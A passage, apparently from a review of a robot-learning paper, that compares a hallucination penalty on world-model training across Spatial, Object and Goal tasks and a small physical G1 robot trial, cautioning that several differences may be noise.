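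| Tasks | No penalty | α = 0.3 | Best α reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% | 0.3 |
| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% | 0.3 |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% | 1 (66.2%) |

The best weight again depends on the task. The paper's explanation is that hallucinations build up more in the Goal tasks, so a stronger penalty helps there, while on the other two groups it discards simulated experience that is imperfect but still useful. The Spatial result is convincing, with a gain of at least 8 points at each of the three reported stages of training. The Goal results are odd, because a moderate penalty did worse than both no penalty and a strong one. If caution had a steady effect, we would expect the moderate penalty to fall between the two or do best. Differences of two to five points may be noise, and the paper does not report how much results varied between training runs. Noise may also explain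 the Object results, where the version without a penalty was ahead after 120 steps and behind after 200.

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on a physical G1, which had to put a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand. In 40 attempts each, the original policy succeeded 27 times, *WoVR* 29 times and the penalised version 32 times. The penalised version's lead of three over *WoVR* could easily be luck. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and they compared different values of α only in simulation.
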